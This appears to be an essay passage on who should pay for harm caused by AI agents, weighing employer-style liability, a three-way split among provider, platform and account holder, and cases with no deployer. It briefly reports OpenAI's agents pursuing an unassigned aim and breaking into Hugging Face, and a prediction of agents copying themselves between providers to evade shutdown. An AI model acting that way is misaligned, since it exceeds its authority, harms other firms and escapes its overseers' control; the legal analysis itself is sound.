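Under employment law in England and the United States, an employer usually has to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Under the same rule, an organisation that deploys a group of AI agents would pay for the harm they do. Someone who suffers a loss would have to show that the organisation deployed the agents, but not which agent was at fault.

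Such a rule also makes precautions worthwhile for the deployer. Suppose a group of purchasing agents has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing £100,000 of damage to other firms, and an enforced limit costing £500 would reduce this to 0.2 per cent. If the deployer has to pay for the damage, spending the £500 saves it £800 a year on average; otherwise it has no financial reason to spend anything. The rule also deals with List's worry about sanctions, because the deployer has assets to pay with.

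*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act for people on online platforms, starts from the related principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk. It divides liability among three parties. The table shows how this would work for a purchasing agent that orders bricks for the merchant through a brickmaker's website.

| Party | Answers for | Example |
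|---|---|---|
| Provider of the agent | Actions outside the agent's authority, missing logs, privacy breaches | The agent orders roof tiles although it may buy only bricks |
| Platform | Refusing valid agents unfairly, careless security | The website lets a stranger order in the merchant's name |
| Account holder | Unlawful or fraudulent instructions, overriding required warnings | The merchant tells the agent to give false credit references |

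This is more lenient towards the merchant than employer-style liability, because the account holder answers mainly for deliberate or knowing misconduct. It may be fairer, since the merchant can't inspect the model, but an injured third party would have to find out what went wrong to know whom to sue. A compromise would make the deployer pay first and let it recover the money from the provider if the agent was defective. The logs would then matter only in a dispute between the two firms.

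Under employer's liability, an employer generally doesn't pay for harm an employee causes while pursuing his own purposes, as when a lorry driver takes a private detour and hits a wall. A deployer might claim the same exception when AI agents pursue an aim nobody assigned, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The exception fits AI agents badly because, unlike a driver, they have no private life and act only because someone is running them. Employer's liability would probably cover the most serious incidents only if courts or legislators dropped this exception.

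Social Europe objects that liability law depends on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, and that thousands of small interactions may contain no single action that caused the harm. This matters less if one organisation runs all the agents, because that organisation pays for the harm whichever agents contributed to it. It is a serious problem if the agents of several firms together overload a price database while each firm keeps within its own limit. A court could divide the damages by number of queries, but the firm that sent the most may not have been the one that could most easily have prevented the failure.

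Some future agents may have no deployer. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident kept running on OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have switched them off. It predicts that other agents will eventually copy themselves between providers and pay for their own computing, which would leave them without a human owner. An employer-style rule could still apply to whoever first released them, if someone could trace the release. Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, explains why such agents would be hard even to stop. Investigators would have to link the harm to a particular agent, find the hardware and whoever was responsible for it, and have the power to force a shutdown, possibly in another country.
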